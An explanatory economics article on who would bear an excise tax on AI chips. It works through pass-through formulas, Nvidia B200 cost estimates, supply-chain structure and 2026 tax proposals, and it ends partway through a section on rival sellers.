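# Who Would Pay a Tax on AI Chips, and How Much It Would Raise Frontier Training Costs

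## What does it mean to ask who bears a tax on AI chips?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor designed for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs. An excise is a tax on one particular good. A government would collect an excise on AI chips from the companies that make or import them, and those companies would try to recover the money from someone else. Economists use the word "incidence" to mean who ends up worse off because of the tax, as distinct from who sends the payment.

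Suppose a chip sells for $40,000 and the government imposes a 20% tax on the seller's pre-tax price. The seller might keep its price the same and add the $8,000 tax, so the buyer pays $48,000. If buyers refuse to pay more than $40,000, the seller has to cut its price to $33,333, which comes to $40,000 with the $6,667 tax. The two sides could also share the cost. If the seller cuts its price to $36,000, the tax is $7,200 and the buyer pays $43,200. The same company sends the tax to the Treasury in all three cases.

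The pass-through rate measures how much of the tax the buyer bears. It is the rise in the price the buyer pays, tax included, divided by the tax per chip. The rate is 100% when the buyer pays $48,000, zero when the buyer still pays $40,000, and 44% when the buyer and seller share the tax ($3,200 divided by $7,200). It can also exceed 100%, which economists call over-shifting. If the seller responded to the tax by raising its own price to $42,000, it would owe $8,400 in tax and charge $50,400, a pass-through rate of about 124% ($10,400 divided by $8,400).

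A chip tax can be a percentage of the price, called an ad valorem tax, or a fixed number of dollars per chip, called a specific tax. Under the 20% ad valorem tax, a seller that cuts its price by $1,000 also cuts the tax by $200, so the buyer saves $1,200. Under a specific tax of $8,000, the same price cut saves the buyer only $1,000. A specific tax also takes up a larger share of the price of cheaper chips. An $8,000 tax is 20% of the price of a $40,000 chip but 80% of the price of a $10,000 one, which gives buyers a reason to choose fewer, more powerful chips.

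Pass-through is a narrower idea than incidence. A seller that adds the full $8,000 tax to its price still receives $40,000 for each chip it sells, but it loses the profit on every sale the higher price prevents. That profit is large for a company with margins as wide as Nvidia's. A buyer that pays $48,000 may recover some of the extra $8,000 from its own customers.

### The competitive benchmark

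The textbook starting point is a market with many sellers and many buyers, none of them large enough to move the price. Two numbers decide the split. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers expand output when the price they receive rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price they pay rises by 1%. For a small tax,

buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

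If the buyer pays p and the tax per chip is t, the seller receives p − t. The market clears when demand at p equals supply at p − t. If the tax rises by a small amount dt, demand changes by D′·dp and supply by S′·(dp − dt), where D′ and S′ are the slopes of the two curves. These changes must be equal, so dp/dt = S′/(S′ − D′). Since D′ is negative, converting the slopes into percentage changes gives the formula above. The side that responds less to price bears more of the tax.

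Suppose there is a fixed $8,000 tax on each $40,000 chip and the demand elasticity is 0.5. The figures below are illustrations rather than estimates, and are based on straight-line supply and demand curves.

| Supply elasticity | Buyers' share | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Change in chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 100% | $48,000 | $40,000 | −10% |
| 2 | 80% | $46,400 | $38,400 | −8% |
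| 0.1 | 17% | $41,333 | $33,333 | −1.7% |
| 0 | 0% | $40,000 | $32,000 | none |

In the second row, the buyer's price rises by 16%, so at an elasticity of 0.5 buyers take 8% fewer chips. The seller's price falls by 4%, so at an elasticity of 2 sellers make 8% fewer, matching the drop in purchases. Buyers respond to price in the same way in all four rows, but their share of the tax ranges from all of it to none, depending on how readily factories can change their output.

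The formula does not depend on who sends the tax to the government. If the law made buyers send in the $8,000, they would offer sellers that much less, and each side would bear the same share as if sellers had sent it in. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) likewise describes a tax on the demand side as raising the total price buyers pay, lowering the price sellers receive, and reducing the quantity sold.

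The AI chip market violates several of the formula's assumptions. The formula assumes that sellers take the market price as given and increase output until the last unit costs as much to make as it sells for. Nvidia sets its own prices, well above marginal cost (the cost of making one more chip), so it has no supply curve and therefore no supply elasticity to put in the formula. How much of a tax such a seller passes on depends on how buyers' price sensitivity changes as the price rises. The price can even rise by more than the tax (over-shifting), which is impossible under the formula.

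The formula also assumes that the price clears the market. When factories are sold out and customers wait for an allocation, some customers would have paid more than the going price. The seller could then add the tax to the bill without losing a sale, even though the bottom row of the table, where supply is fixed, shows the seller bearing the whole tax. Finally, the elasticities describe behavior near the starting price, and a 20% tax is a sizable change.

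### The chain a tax would travel along

The tax would apply partway along a supply chain in which most companies both buy and sell. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes the processors for Nvidia and most of its rivals. It also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit, using a process it calls CoWoS. Nvidia designs the chip, buys these inputs and sells the finished product. It competes with AMD and with the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers.

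Server builders such as Foxconn, Quanta and Dell mount the chips in racks with networking and cooling. The largest buyers of these racks are the hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large data centers, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave also buy them. The cloud companies rent computing power to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell to users.

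Even the "maker or importer" of an AI chip can be hard to identify. Nvidia has no factories of its own, and according to Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026), 90% of advanced chips are made abroad. Many chips enter the United States already inside a server, so the importer may be the server builder. A workable excise would have to cover chips inside finished machines.

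The burden of the tax can shift from the point of collection back to suppliers or forward to buyers. If Nvidia sells fewer chips, it orders fewer parts and may press TSMC and the memory makers for lower prices, but they have little reason to agree while other customers want the same capacity. A server builder that pays more for chips charges more for racks, and a cloud company tries to recover the added cost through rental fees over the years the chips are in use. A developer facing higher fees can raise its prices, tighten usage limits, train smaller models or accept lower profits.

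Each step in the supply chain has its own pass-through rate, and the rates multiply. If Nvidia passes on 80% of the tax and a cloud company passes on 75% of its own cost increase, developers pay 60 cents of each tax dollar. Nvidia and the cloud company each absorb 20 cents, ignoring lost sales.

Google is an awkward case because it covers most of the chain itself. It designs TPUs, installs them in its own data centers, trains its Gemini models on them and sells the service to users. When Google uses its own TPUs, there is no sale and therefore no price to take 20% of. Unlike a specific tax, an ad valorem tax would require an invented price.

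### What lawmakers have proposed to tax

None of the prominent federal bills of 2026 would put an excise on the chips themselves, but the idea appears in commentary. Kritik Bakis' *The Case for Taxing AI* (2025) lists chips, energy and computing time as the most practical things to tax. The executive branch has gone further than Congress, with a 15% fee on certain chip sales to China in 2025 and a 25% import tariff in January 2026.

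Most of the bills would tax something further down the supply chain than chips. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* uses the word "excise", but for a tax on "systemically important AI activity". According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), the tax is a one-time charge, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax digital advertising revenue, AI usage and "excess profits". According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), a House bill from Representative Greg Casar would tax AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

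Electricity and data centers are the other favored targets. Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use, apparently the first in the United States, according to Faivre and Cen. Senator Ron Wyden wants an excise on data centers, Bramwell (2026) reported in October in *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*. The August white paper behind that idea proposed taxing operators' gross receipts at a percentage rate in the "low single digits", according to Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*.

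Two other measures come closer to taxing chips. Senator Mark Warner's bill would stop companies from deducting the full cost of equipment in AI data centers in the year they buy it. That equipment includes chips, so delaying the deductions would raise their after-tax cost somewhat. Lautz and colleagues estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, with small revenue losses in the last three as companies claim the delayed deductions.

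The other measure is the ordinary state sales tax, which is an ad valorem tax on chips when it applies to them, but it usually doesn't apply. Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains* counts 38 states with incentives for data centers, and in 37 of them the main incentive is a sales tax exemption that covers chips and servers. A state that repeals its exemption starts taxing AI chips without passing a specific chip tax. Washington did this for replacement servers from July 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Data Center Bill Shows Skepticism of Development Costs*. Its governor, Bob Ferguson, now wants to end the exemption for new data centers too, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. Senator Bernie Moreno's RECLAIM Act would have a similar effect at the federal level by taxing state and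 local incentives for large AI data centers at 100%. The Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* lists exemptions for servers and chips among those incentives.

### Rival claims about who pays

People on both sides of this debate say confidently who would pay, but they seldom give a pass-through rate. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, has the most complete catalogue. It lists two chip taxes, a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Under "Who pays", it names data center operators and chip importers and exporters. This is a reasonable list of who would hand over the money, but it would need incompatible assumptions to also describe who would bear the tax. Data center operators bear the whole tax only if sellers pass all of it on, and exporters bear the whole tax only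 if they can pass none of it on.

Faivre and Cen are more careful to distinguish the taxpayer, the remitter and the incidence, which they say depends on elasticity and market structure. They warn that the burden of a tax on AI firms may fall on consumers, business customers or smaller firms. They also note that a tax meant to discourage an activity works by raising the price buyers pay. People who support a chip tax to slow frontier training should therefore hope for high pass-through, while those who support the same tax to capture a share of Nvidia's profits should hope for low pass-through.

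Gordon and Patel of the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the costs of a token tax can spread across the economy because AI is an input to other production. This assumes that some of the tax is passed on in prices, but they don't say how much. The Center similarly predicted that the 2025 export fee would raise the price of American chips in China.

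ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a tax on computing power would raise the cost of deploying AI whether the law charged it to data centers or to consumers. This fits the benchmark, in which it doesn't matter who remits the tax, but it leaves out the chip seller, who might absorb part of a tax on chips. The Cato Institute (2026) holds that taxes on inputs such as GPUs "pyramid" through the products that depend on them.

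The economist Brian Albrecht gives the fullest version of this case in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). He argues that the cost would cascade through every product that uses AI, and compares it to a 10% tariff on car parts that becomes a 30% effective tax on the finished car. The comparison is doubtful for a chip excise. Even if every company in the chain adds a fixed percentage markup, a 10% rise in the cost of one input cannot raise the final price by more than 10%. Reaching 30% requires something else, such as parts crossing a border several times and incurring the tariff each time. An excise that the government collects once per chip does not build up that way.

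Albrecht also expects a tax in one country to push training abroad. In the benchmark, data center operators that can move make demand for the taxed chips more elastic, which shifts the burden toward sellers. But Nvidia can sell the same chips in other countries, which makes supply to the taxing country more elastic and shifts the burden back to the buyers who stay.

Albrecht's most important assumption is that the supply of capital is elastic. Investors who can put their money elsewhere won't accept a lower return for long, so others end up bearing a tax on capital. Albrecht thinks it falls mainly on workers, through lower wages. The assumption is plausible for data centers over a period of years, but less convincing for a chip designer whose price includes much more profit than it needs to keep supplying chips. Gordon and Patel observe that a tax on a true windfall doesn't reduce the investment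 that produced it. A chip excise applies to every chip regardless of profit, so it is not a windfall tax. How closely it could work like one depends on how much of the $40,000 price is profit.

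## Where does the money in the price of an AI chip go?

Most of the price of a leading AI chip is gross profit for Nvidia. Nvidia began selling its B200 data-center GPU in quantity in late 2024. The chip sells for $30,000 to $40,000 and costs about $6,400 to make, according to *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's gross margin on the bare chip is 79% at the lower price and 84% at the higher one.

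### What a B200 costs to make

Nvidia does not publish the cost of a single chip, so Epoch AI adds it up from the parts.

| Part of the cost | Estimate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 192 gigabytes at $14 to $17 each |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue, spread over 4.5 to 5 million chips |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 65% to 95% of packages work |
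| Processor | $900 | Two pieces of silicon from a $17,000 wafer, of which 40% to 70% work |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing | $500 | The remainder of the $6,400 |

The processor is cheap. TSMC makes it on 12-inch silicon wafers, and each B200 needs two pieces of about 800 square millimeters. Roughly 64 pieces of that size fit on a wafer. If 60% of them work, Nvidia gets about 38 good ones for the $17,000 it pays per wafer, which comes to around $440 each, or $880 per B200.

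Packaging is harder to price because TSMC does not say what it charges Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates how much of TSMC's advanced packaging revenue comes from CoWoS and how much of the CoWoS revenue comes from Nvidia, then divides by the number of chips Nvidia ships.

When a package fails its tests, Nvidia cannot recover the memory and silicon inside it, which cost about $3,800 per chip. If four packages in five work, Nvidia has to buy $4,750 worth of parts for every chip it can sell, so failures add $950 to the cost of each chip sold.

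To combine these ranges, Epoch AI runs a simulation that repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input and adds up the cost. Packaging losses are the least certain item, at $420 to $1,700. Going from the low to the high end of that range alone raises the total from about $5,800 to $7,100 and lowers the margin on a $40,000 chip from 85% to 82%. Uncertainty about whether the chip sells for $30,000 or $40,000 affects the margin more.

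U.S. export restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, allow a rough check of the method. After the restrictions took effect in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. Companies value inventory at what it cost to produce, so dividing the write-off by the cost of one H20 should give the number of unsold chips. Epoch AI's cost estimate gives 600,000 to 700,000, the same range as independent reports. But the H20 used an older, more reliable packaging process, so the match is weak evidence about the B200's packaging losses.

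### Memory's growing share

Epoch AI has also estimated component spending for all AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Memory's share rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, and the share for circuit boards, power delivery and other small parts fell from 15% to about 10%. The processor's share stayed near 13% or 14%. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

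These shares are uncertain because every component's cost is uncertain. If only memory's cost varies, its share at the end of 2025 is between 60% and 67%. If memory's cost is at one extreme and all the other components' costs are at the opposite extreme, the range widens to 54% to 73%. This overlaps with the equivalent range for early 2024, which is 42% to 62%. Such a combination of extremes is unlikely, so memory's share almost certainly grew, but perhaps by more or less than 11 points.

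Memory is only 45% of the cost of a B200 in the table above, partly because the table lists ruined memory under packaging failures. The industry figures count ruined memory as memory spending, and doing the same for the B200 raises memory's share to about 57%. By the end of 2025, Nvidia was also selling more of the newer B300, which has 288 gigabytes of memory instead of the B200's 192.

Nvidia's 2026 chip, Rubin, has the same 288 gigabytes of memory but uses a newer, more expensive generation, HBM4. Money Today (2026), a South Korean business newspaper, attributes memory's rising share to this upgrade and to tight supply, which has raised memory prices in general.

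Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* puts the cost of a Vera Rubin "Superchip", a board with two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU, at $38,902. Memory makes up 62% of that, up from 53% for the previous generation. The article gives no source for the breakdown, and its memory total seems to include HBM for only one of the two GPUs. Adding the second GPU's HBM would raise the share to at least two-thirds. The 62% is also not comparable with Epoch AI's 63%, because most of the memory cost (about $19,400 per board) is for a different kind of memory that serves the CPU.

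The HBM4 in each Rubin GPU costs about $4,900 in this breakdown, or $17 per gigabyte. The investment bank Bernstein expects HBM4 to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, according to Zafar in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. At that price, the memory in one Rubin GPU would cost $15,300, more than twice the production cost of a whole B200. Nvidia is reportedly already economizing by cutting the memory stacks in a later chip, Rubin Ultra, from twelve layers to eight, according to Wang (2026) in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*.

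### Why Nvidia's overall margin is lower

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, several points below the estimate for a bare B200, probably mainly because it sells few bare chips. Most of its revenue comes from boards, trays and racks that combine GPUs with CPUs, memory and networking equipment, and Epoch AI expects these other parts to carry lower margins. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, also cites the different cost structures of the parts in a rack.

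Nvidia's margins on the other parts can be lower than its margin on the GPU without being low by ordinary standards. Suppose Nvidia sells a $40,000 GPU together with $20,000 of other equipment that costs Nvidia $8,700. Its margin is 84% on the GPU and 56.5% on the other equipment, or 74.8% on the whole $60,000. These figures are made up because Nvidia does not report margins by component. The comparison also mixes product generations, because the October quarter included the first Rubin racks.

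When GPUs are sold as part of a rack, the size of a chip tax depends on whether it covers only the GPUs or the whole rack. Morgan Stanley estimates that hyperscalers will pay about $7.8 million for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, including $55,000 for each GPU (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*). The GPUs therefore account for about $4 million, or half the price of the rack. A 20% excise would come to $0.8 million on the GPUs alone and $1.6 million on the whole rack.

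Nvidia also sells the CPUs and much of the networking equipment, so it has some freedom in how it divides the total price between the GPU and the other parts. Under an ad valorem tax on GPUs alone, it could reduce the tax by lowering the GPU price and charging more for the untaxed parts. A specific tax would remove that incentive.

### The cost of one more chip

The $6,400 leaves out the cost of designing the chip. Nvidia's operating expenses, which cover research, sales and administration, were $9.2 billion in the October quarter, or about 8% of its $115.8 billion in revenue. Designing a chip costs the same whether Nvidia sells one million or five million, and Nvidia spends most of that money before the first sale. Its short-run response to a new tax therefore depends on how the price affects sales and what each additional chip costs to make, not on the design cost.

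Over a longer period, Nvidia's margins do have to cover the cost of its research, or it would have no reason to design the next chip. But they could shrink a lot and still do so, since its gross profit in the October quarter was about $87 billion, more than nine times its operating expenses.

In the previous section's example, buyers refuse to pay more than $40,000, so a 20% tax leaves the seller with $33,333. If the chip is a B200 and operating expenses take 8% of the original price, Nvidia would keep about $23,700 per chip, down from $30,400. The current chip would still be profitable, but a tax that cut expected profits by that much might persuade Nvidia to spend less on future designs.

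The $6,400 figure is an average cost, which can differ from marginal cost. While packaging yields are improving, the next chip costs less than the average one. Rising memory prices have the opposite effect. Nvidia records each chip at the price it paid for the parts, sometimes months earlier or under a long-term contract. If memory prices have risen since then, making an additional chip may require buying memory at the new price.

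Accounts also leave out the cost of scarce capacity. If TSMC has no packaging slots to spare, an extra B200 displaces another Nvidia product, and the profit Nvidia loses on that product is part of the B200's marginal cost. But if Nvidia has already committed to buying parts that it cannot resell or use elsewhere, using them in one more chip costs it nothing extra.

For reasons like these, economists are wary of reading markups off company accounts. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on concentration in the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) repeats the economist Chad Syverson's warning that such estimates rest on strong assumptions. The finding that the B200 has a large markup is fairly robust, though. Even if the chip's marginal cost were twice the estimate, a $40,000 price would be about three times that cost. At the estimated cost, Nvidia loses $33,600 of gross profit for each sale it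 loses to a higher price.

### Suppliers' market power and profits

Nvidia's production costs are revenue for its suppliers, who also keep some of it as profit. Whether a tax could reduce those profits depends partly on how many other suppliers Nvidia could buy from and how many other customers the suppliers could sell to. Akimitsu puts the largest seller's share of AI accelerators at 86%, and that seller is plainly Nvidia. The table shows the suppliers' market shares alongside Epoch AI's estimates of how much of each input Nvidia used in 2025.

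| Input | Largest supplier's share | Nvidia's share of use, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | 69% |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 59% |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, about 90% | 7% |

Nvidia is the dominant customer for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and its share of purchases has risen from 46% in 2024. That should help it in negotiations, but it has only three possible suppliers. Before Rubin began shipping, the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Micron had effectively no chance of supplying Nvidia's HBM4, which would leave SK Hynix and Samsung. Nvidia buys a much smaller share of TSMC's advanced processors. According to Epoch AI, Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity than all four AI chip designers combined.

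The suppliers' profits on AI chips are hard to estimate. The memory makers do not consistently report revenue from high-bandwidth memory separately, and TSMC does not disclose Nvidia's share of its packaging revenue. Company-wide gross margins are a rough guide because they also cover phone processors and ordinary computer memory.

The suppliers' profit margins make little difference to how the price of a B200 is split. The memory makers and TSMC together receive about $5,900 per chip, including payment for the parts that Nvidia loses in packaging. Their combined gross profit would be about $3,000 at a 50% gross margin and about $4,400 at Nvidia's margin, which is still only 11% of a $40,000 price.

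This also limits how much of a tax Nvidia could push back onto its suppliers. Akimitsu uses the standard economic result that a small percentage change in an input's price changes a product's cost by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of the cost. Memory is 45% of the B200's production cost, so a 10% cut in memory prices would lower that cost by 4.5%, or $290. A 20% tax on a $40,000 chip would be $8,000, far more than that saving.

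Memory could become a larger share of Rubin's price. At $17 per gigabyte, HBM4 makes up about 9% of the $55,000 that Morgan Stanley expects hyperscalers to pay for the GPU. At the $53 per gigabyte that Bernstein forecasts, it would make up 28% if the GPU's price stayed the same, or 23% if Nvidia raised the price to cover the extra memory cost, as Bernstein expects. The forecast rise in memory prices seems to reflect strong demand more than higher production costs, so most of it would probably be profit for the memory makers. A tax that relied on Nvidia's margin alone would then miss a growing share of the profit in the chip.

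### What the largest buyers pay

Hyperscalers get a modest discount. They pay around 5% to 10% less than smaller cloud companies for servers with Nvidia's last two generations of chips before Rubin, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Epoch AI. Hyperscalers made up slightly more than half of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026.

If smaller buyers pay $40,000 for a chip and the same discount applies, hyperscalers pay $36,000 to $38,000. Nvidia's margin at $36,000 would still be 82%. But the discount is on whole servers, so some of it may come from the companies that build them.

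The type of tax would affect the price gap between large and small buyers. If Nvidia passed on a 20% ad valorem tax in full, a large buyer with the 10% discount would pay $43,200 and a smaller buyer $48,000, widening the gap from $4,000 to $4,800. A specific tax passed on in full would leave the gap at $4,000.

### Dividing a $40,000 chip

The table below divides the price of a B200 sold at $40,000. It splits the cost of parts lost in packaging between the memory makers and TSMC in proportion to what Nvidia pays for the memory and the processor. It counts Nvidia's operating expenses as 8% of the price, their share of its revenue in the October 2026 quarter. Suppliers' amounts are what Nvidia pays them, before subtracting their own costs.

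| Recipient | Amount | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia: operating profit, before income tax | $30,400 | 76% |
| Nvidia: research, sales and administration | $3,200 | 8% |
| SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron: memory | $3,700 | 9% |
| TSMC: processor and packaging | $2,200 | 6% |
| Other suppliers: circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing | $500 | 1% |

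## How much of a tax does a dominant chip seller pass on if it can expand output?

A dominant seller that can make as many chips as it likes might pass on a small part of a tax, all of it, or several times the tax. The amount depends mostly on the shape of the demand curve, which nobody has measured well for AI chips. It also depends on the type of tax, because when most of a chip's price is profit, a percentage tax raises the buyer's price by much less than a fixed-dollar tax of the same initial size.

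### The monopoly formula

Suppose a company is the only seller of AI chips, charges $40,000 for each one and can make any number of extra chips for $10,000 each. Its gross margin is 75%, close to Nvidia's company-wide figure. To sell more chips, it has to lower the price for everyone. If it sells 100 chips and must cut the price by $300 to sell one more, it takes in about $40,000 from the extra sale but loses $30,000 on the other 100. The added revenue of about $10,000 roughly equals the cost of making the chip, so the company has no reason to change its price.

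Let P(Q) be the price at which Q chips sell. P′ is the slope of that curve, which is negative, and P″ is the rate at which the slope changes. One more sale adds P + QP′ to revenue. If each chip costs c to make and the government collects a specific tax of t, profit is highest where

P + QP′ = c + t

When the tax rises by a small amount dt, the left side has to rise by the same amount. A change in output of dQ changes the left side by (2P′ + QP″)·dQ, so dQ = dt/(2P′ + QP″). The price changes by P′·dQ, which gives

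pass-through rate = P′/(2P′ + QP″) = 1/(2 + QP″/P′)

The term QP″/P′ measures demand curvature. It is zero for a straight-line demand curve, so the seller passes on exactly half of a specific tax, however large its margin.

Pass-through is higher when the buyers who remain after a price rise are less sensitive to further increases. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger 2012, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2013) connects this to how widely buyers' valuations vary. Weyl and Fabinger expect high pass-through for niche products that a few people value far more than others do. Pass-through is lower for a product that saves every buyer about the same amount of money, because a small price rise can drive many of them away at once.

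Another common assumption is constant elasticity, which means that a 1% price rise always cuts sales by the same percentage, e. In that case QP″/P′ equals −(1 + 1/e), and the pass-through rate is e/(e − 1). The seller's margin reveals e, because the condition for maximum profit before the tax can be rearranged as

(P − c)/P = 1/e

With constant elasticity, the seller always charges the same multiple of its marginal cost, and it treats the tax as part of that cost. A 75% margin implies an elasticity of 4/3 and a price of four times marginal cost, so each dollar of specific tax raises the price by four dollars, a pass-through rate of 400%.

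This result is very sensitive to the margin. If a B200 sells for $40,000 and costs $6,400 to make, the multiple is 6.25, and an $8,000 tax would raise the price by $50,000. With a straight-line demand curve, the same tax would still raise the price by $4,000.

Exponential demand lies between these cases. Each $1,000 price increase drives away the same percentage of the remaining buyers, and the seller passes on exactly 100% of a specific tax. *A Note on the Effect of Cost Changes on Prices* (Bulow and Pfleiderer, 1983) proposed the family of curves that includes all three. Along each curve, pass-through is the same at every price, so the formula for a small tax also works for a large one.

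### Why high margins blunt a percentage tax

Under an ad valorem tax at rate r, a buyer who pays P leaves the seller with P/(1 + r). The seller's profit is

(P/(1 + r) − c)·Q = [P − (1 + r)c]·Q/(1 + r)

Dividing by 1 + r lowers the profit at every price by the same proportion, so it does not affect which price is most profitable. The seller therefore sets the buyer's price as if its marginal cost had risen from c to (1 + r)c. If a chip costs $10,000 to make, a 20% tax has the same effect on the buyer's price as a $2,000 cost increase, even though the tax itself may be close to $8,000.

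*Multi-Dimensional Pass-Through and Welfare Measures under Imperfect Competition* (Adachi and Fabinger, 2017) gives a more general version that covers both per-unit and ad valorem taxes. The effective marginal cost is (t + c)/(1 − v), where t is the per-unit tax, c is the marginal cost, and v is the ad valorem tax as a share of the buyer's price. A 20% tax on the seller's price is one-sixth of the buyer's price, so with no per-unit tax, a marginal cost of $10,000 becomes an effective marginal cost of $10,000/(5/6) = $12,000.

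A tax on pure profit would not change the price, because the price that maximizes profit also maximizes any fixed share of it. A percentage tax on a high-margin chip is mostly a tax on profit, and only the part that falls on production costs gives the seller a reason to raise the price. For a small tax, the pass-through rate of a percentage (ad valorem) tax equals that of a fixed per-chip (specific) tax multiplied by one minus the gross margin, so at a 75% margin it is a quarter as large.

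The table compares a 20% ad valorem tax with an $8,000 specific tax. In every row the chip sells for $40,000 before the tax and costs $10,000 to make.

| Tax | Demand curve | Buyer pays | Pass-through rate | Change in chips sold | Change in seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% ad valorem | Straight line | $41,000 | 15% | −3% | −22% |
| 20% ad valorem | Exponential | $42,000 | 29% | −6% | −22% |
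| 20% ad valorem | Constant elasticity | $48,000 | 100% | −22% | −22% |
| $8,000 specific | Straight line | $44,000 | 50% | −13% | −25% |
| $8,000 specific | Exponential | $48,000 | 100% | −23% | −23% |
| $8,000 specific | Constant elasticity | $72,000 | 400% | −54% | −18% |

In the first row, the seller receives $34,167 and the government $6,833. The buyer pays $1,000 more than before, which is 15% of the tax.

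A specific tax of $2,000 per chip would lead to the same buyer prices as the 20% ad valorem tax, which would raise between $6,833 and $8,000 per chip. Because buyers would also buy the same number of chips under either tax, the ad valorem tax's extra revenue would come entirely out of the seller's profit.

*The Comparison Between Ad Valorem and Specific Taxation under Imperfect Competition* (Delipalla and Keen, 1991) finds the same pattern in markets with a few competing sellers. Relying mainly on ad valorem rather than specific taxes lowers consumer prices and raises tax revenue, and it also lowers profits if new companies cannot enter. Kotsogiannis and Serfes (2010) showed that the usual case for ad valorem taxes can fail when companies' costs are uncertain, but this matters less for a chip whose margin would be large under any plausible cost estimate.

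A government that wants a share of Nvidia's profits should therefore prefer an ad valorem tax, but a specific tax would do more to reduce the number of chips companies buy.

### Why the seller loses even when the price rises by more than the tax

In the last row of the table, the seller's profit on each chip rises from $30,000 to $54,000. Its total profit still falls by 18%, because it sells fewer than half as many chips.

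A monopolist can never gain from a tax in this way. It could have charged $72,000 before the tax and chose $40,000 because that was more profitable. The tax lowers its profit at every price, so the most it can earn with the tax is less than the most it could earn without it.

Weyl and Fabinger show that the first dollar of a specific tax costs a monopolist a full dollar on every chip it sells, whatever the pass-through rate. The seller was already charging its most profitable price, so a small change in price makes almost no difference to its profit. Buyers also bear the price increase. If the pass-through rate is 50%, the seller loses $1 per chip, buyers lose 50 cents and the government collects $1. In a competitive market with the same pass-through rate, sellers and buyers would each lose 50 cents.

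The seller's loss is therefore much easier to predict than the buyer's. In the table, the buyer's price ranges from $41,000 to $72,000, while the seller's profit falls by 18% to 25% in every case.

A tax therefore reduces a monopolist's profits and only sometimes raises the buyer's price by the full amount, contrary to the common claim that a monopolist "simply passes on" a tax. In the example, a 20% tax raises the buyer's price by 20% if demand has constant elasticity, but by only 2.5% if the demand curve is a straight line. Albrecht argues that a compute tax cascades into every product that uses AI, but does not consider the chip seller's market power.

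A monopolist that already charges its most profitable price would absorb a tax on pure profit, but it would raise its price in response to an excise, which makes each sale more expensive. Before the tax, the last chip sold added about $10,000 to revenue and cost $10,000 to make. With a specific tax of $8,000 per chip, the seller would lose about $8,000 by continuing to make that sale, so it raises its price and sells fewer chips.

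### Rising costs and rival sellers

Marginal cost may rise as the seller makes more chips, for example because it has to pay more for memory. Weyl and Fabinger's monopoly formula allows for this:

pass-through rate = 1/[1 + (e − 1)/s + k]

Here e is the elasticity of demand, and k equals 1 + QP″/P′, where QP″/P′ is the earlier curvature term. The new term, s, is the percentage by which output can rise before marginal cost goes up by 1%. If marginal cost is constant, s is infinite and the middle term disappears, leaving the earlier formula.

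Rising marginal costs reduce pass-through because cutting output lowers the seller's marginal cost, which offsets part of the tax. With a demand elasticity (e) of 4/3 and a supply elasticity (s) of 2, the pass-through rate of a specific tax is 46% under linear demand and 240% under constant-elasticity demand, compared with 50% and 400% if marginal cost were constant. If output could hardly expand, the rate would approach zero.

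Rivals matter too. Weyl and Fabinger measure the strength of competition with a "conduct parameter", θ, which equals the profit margin multiplied by the elasticity of demand for the whole market. It is 1 for a monopoly and 0 for perfect competition. For similar companies with constant marginal costs, the formula becomes

pass-through rate = 1/(1 + θk + h)

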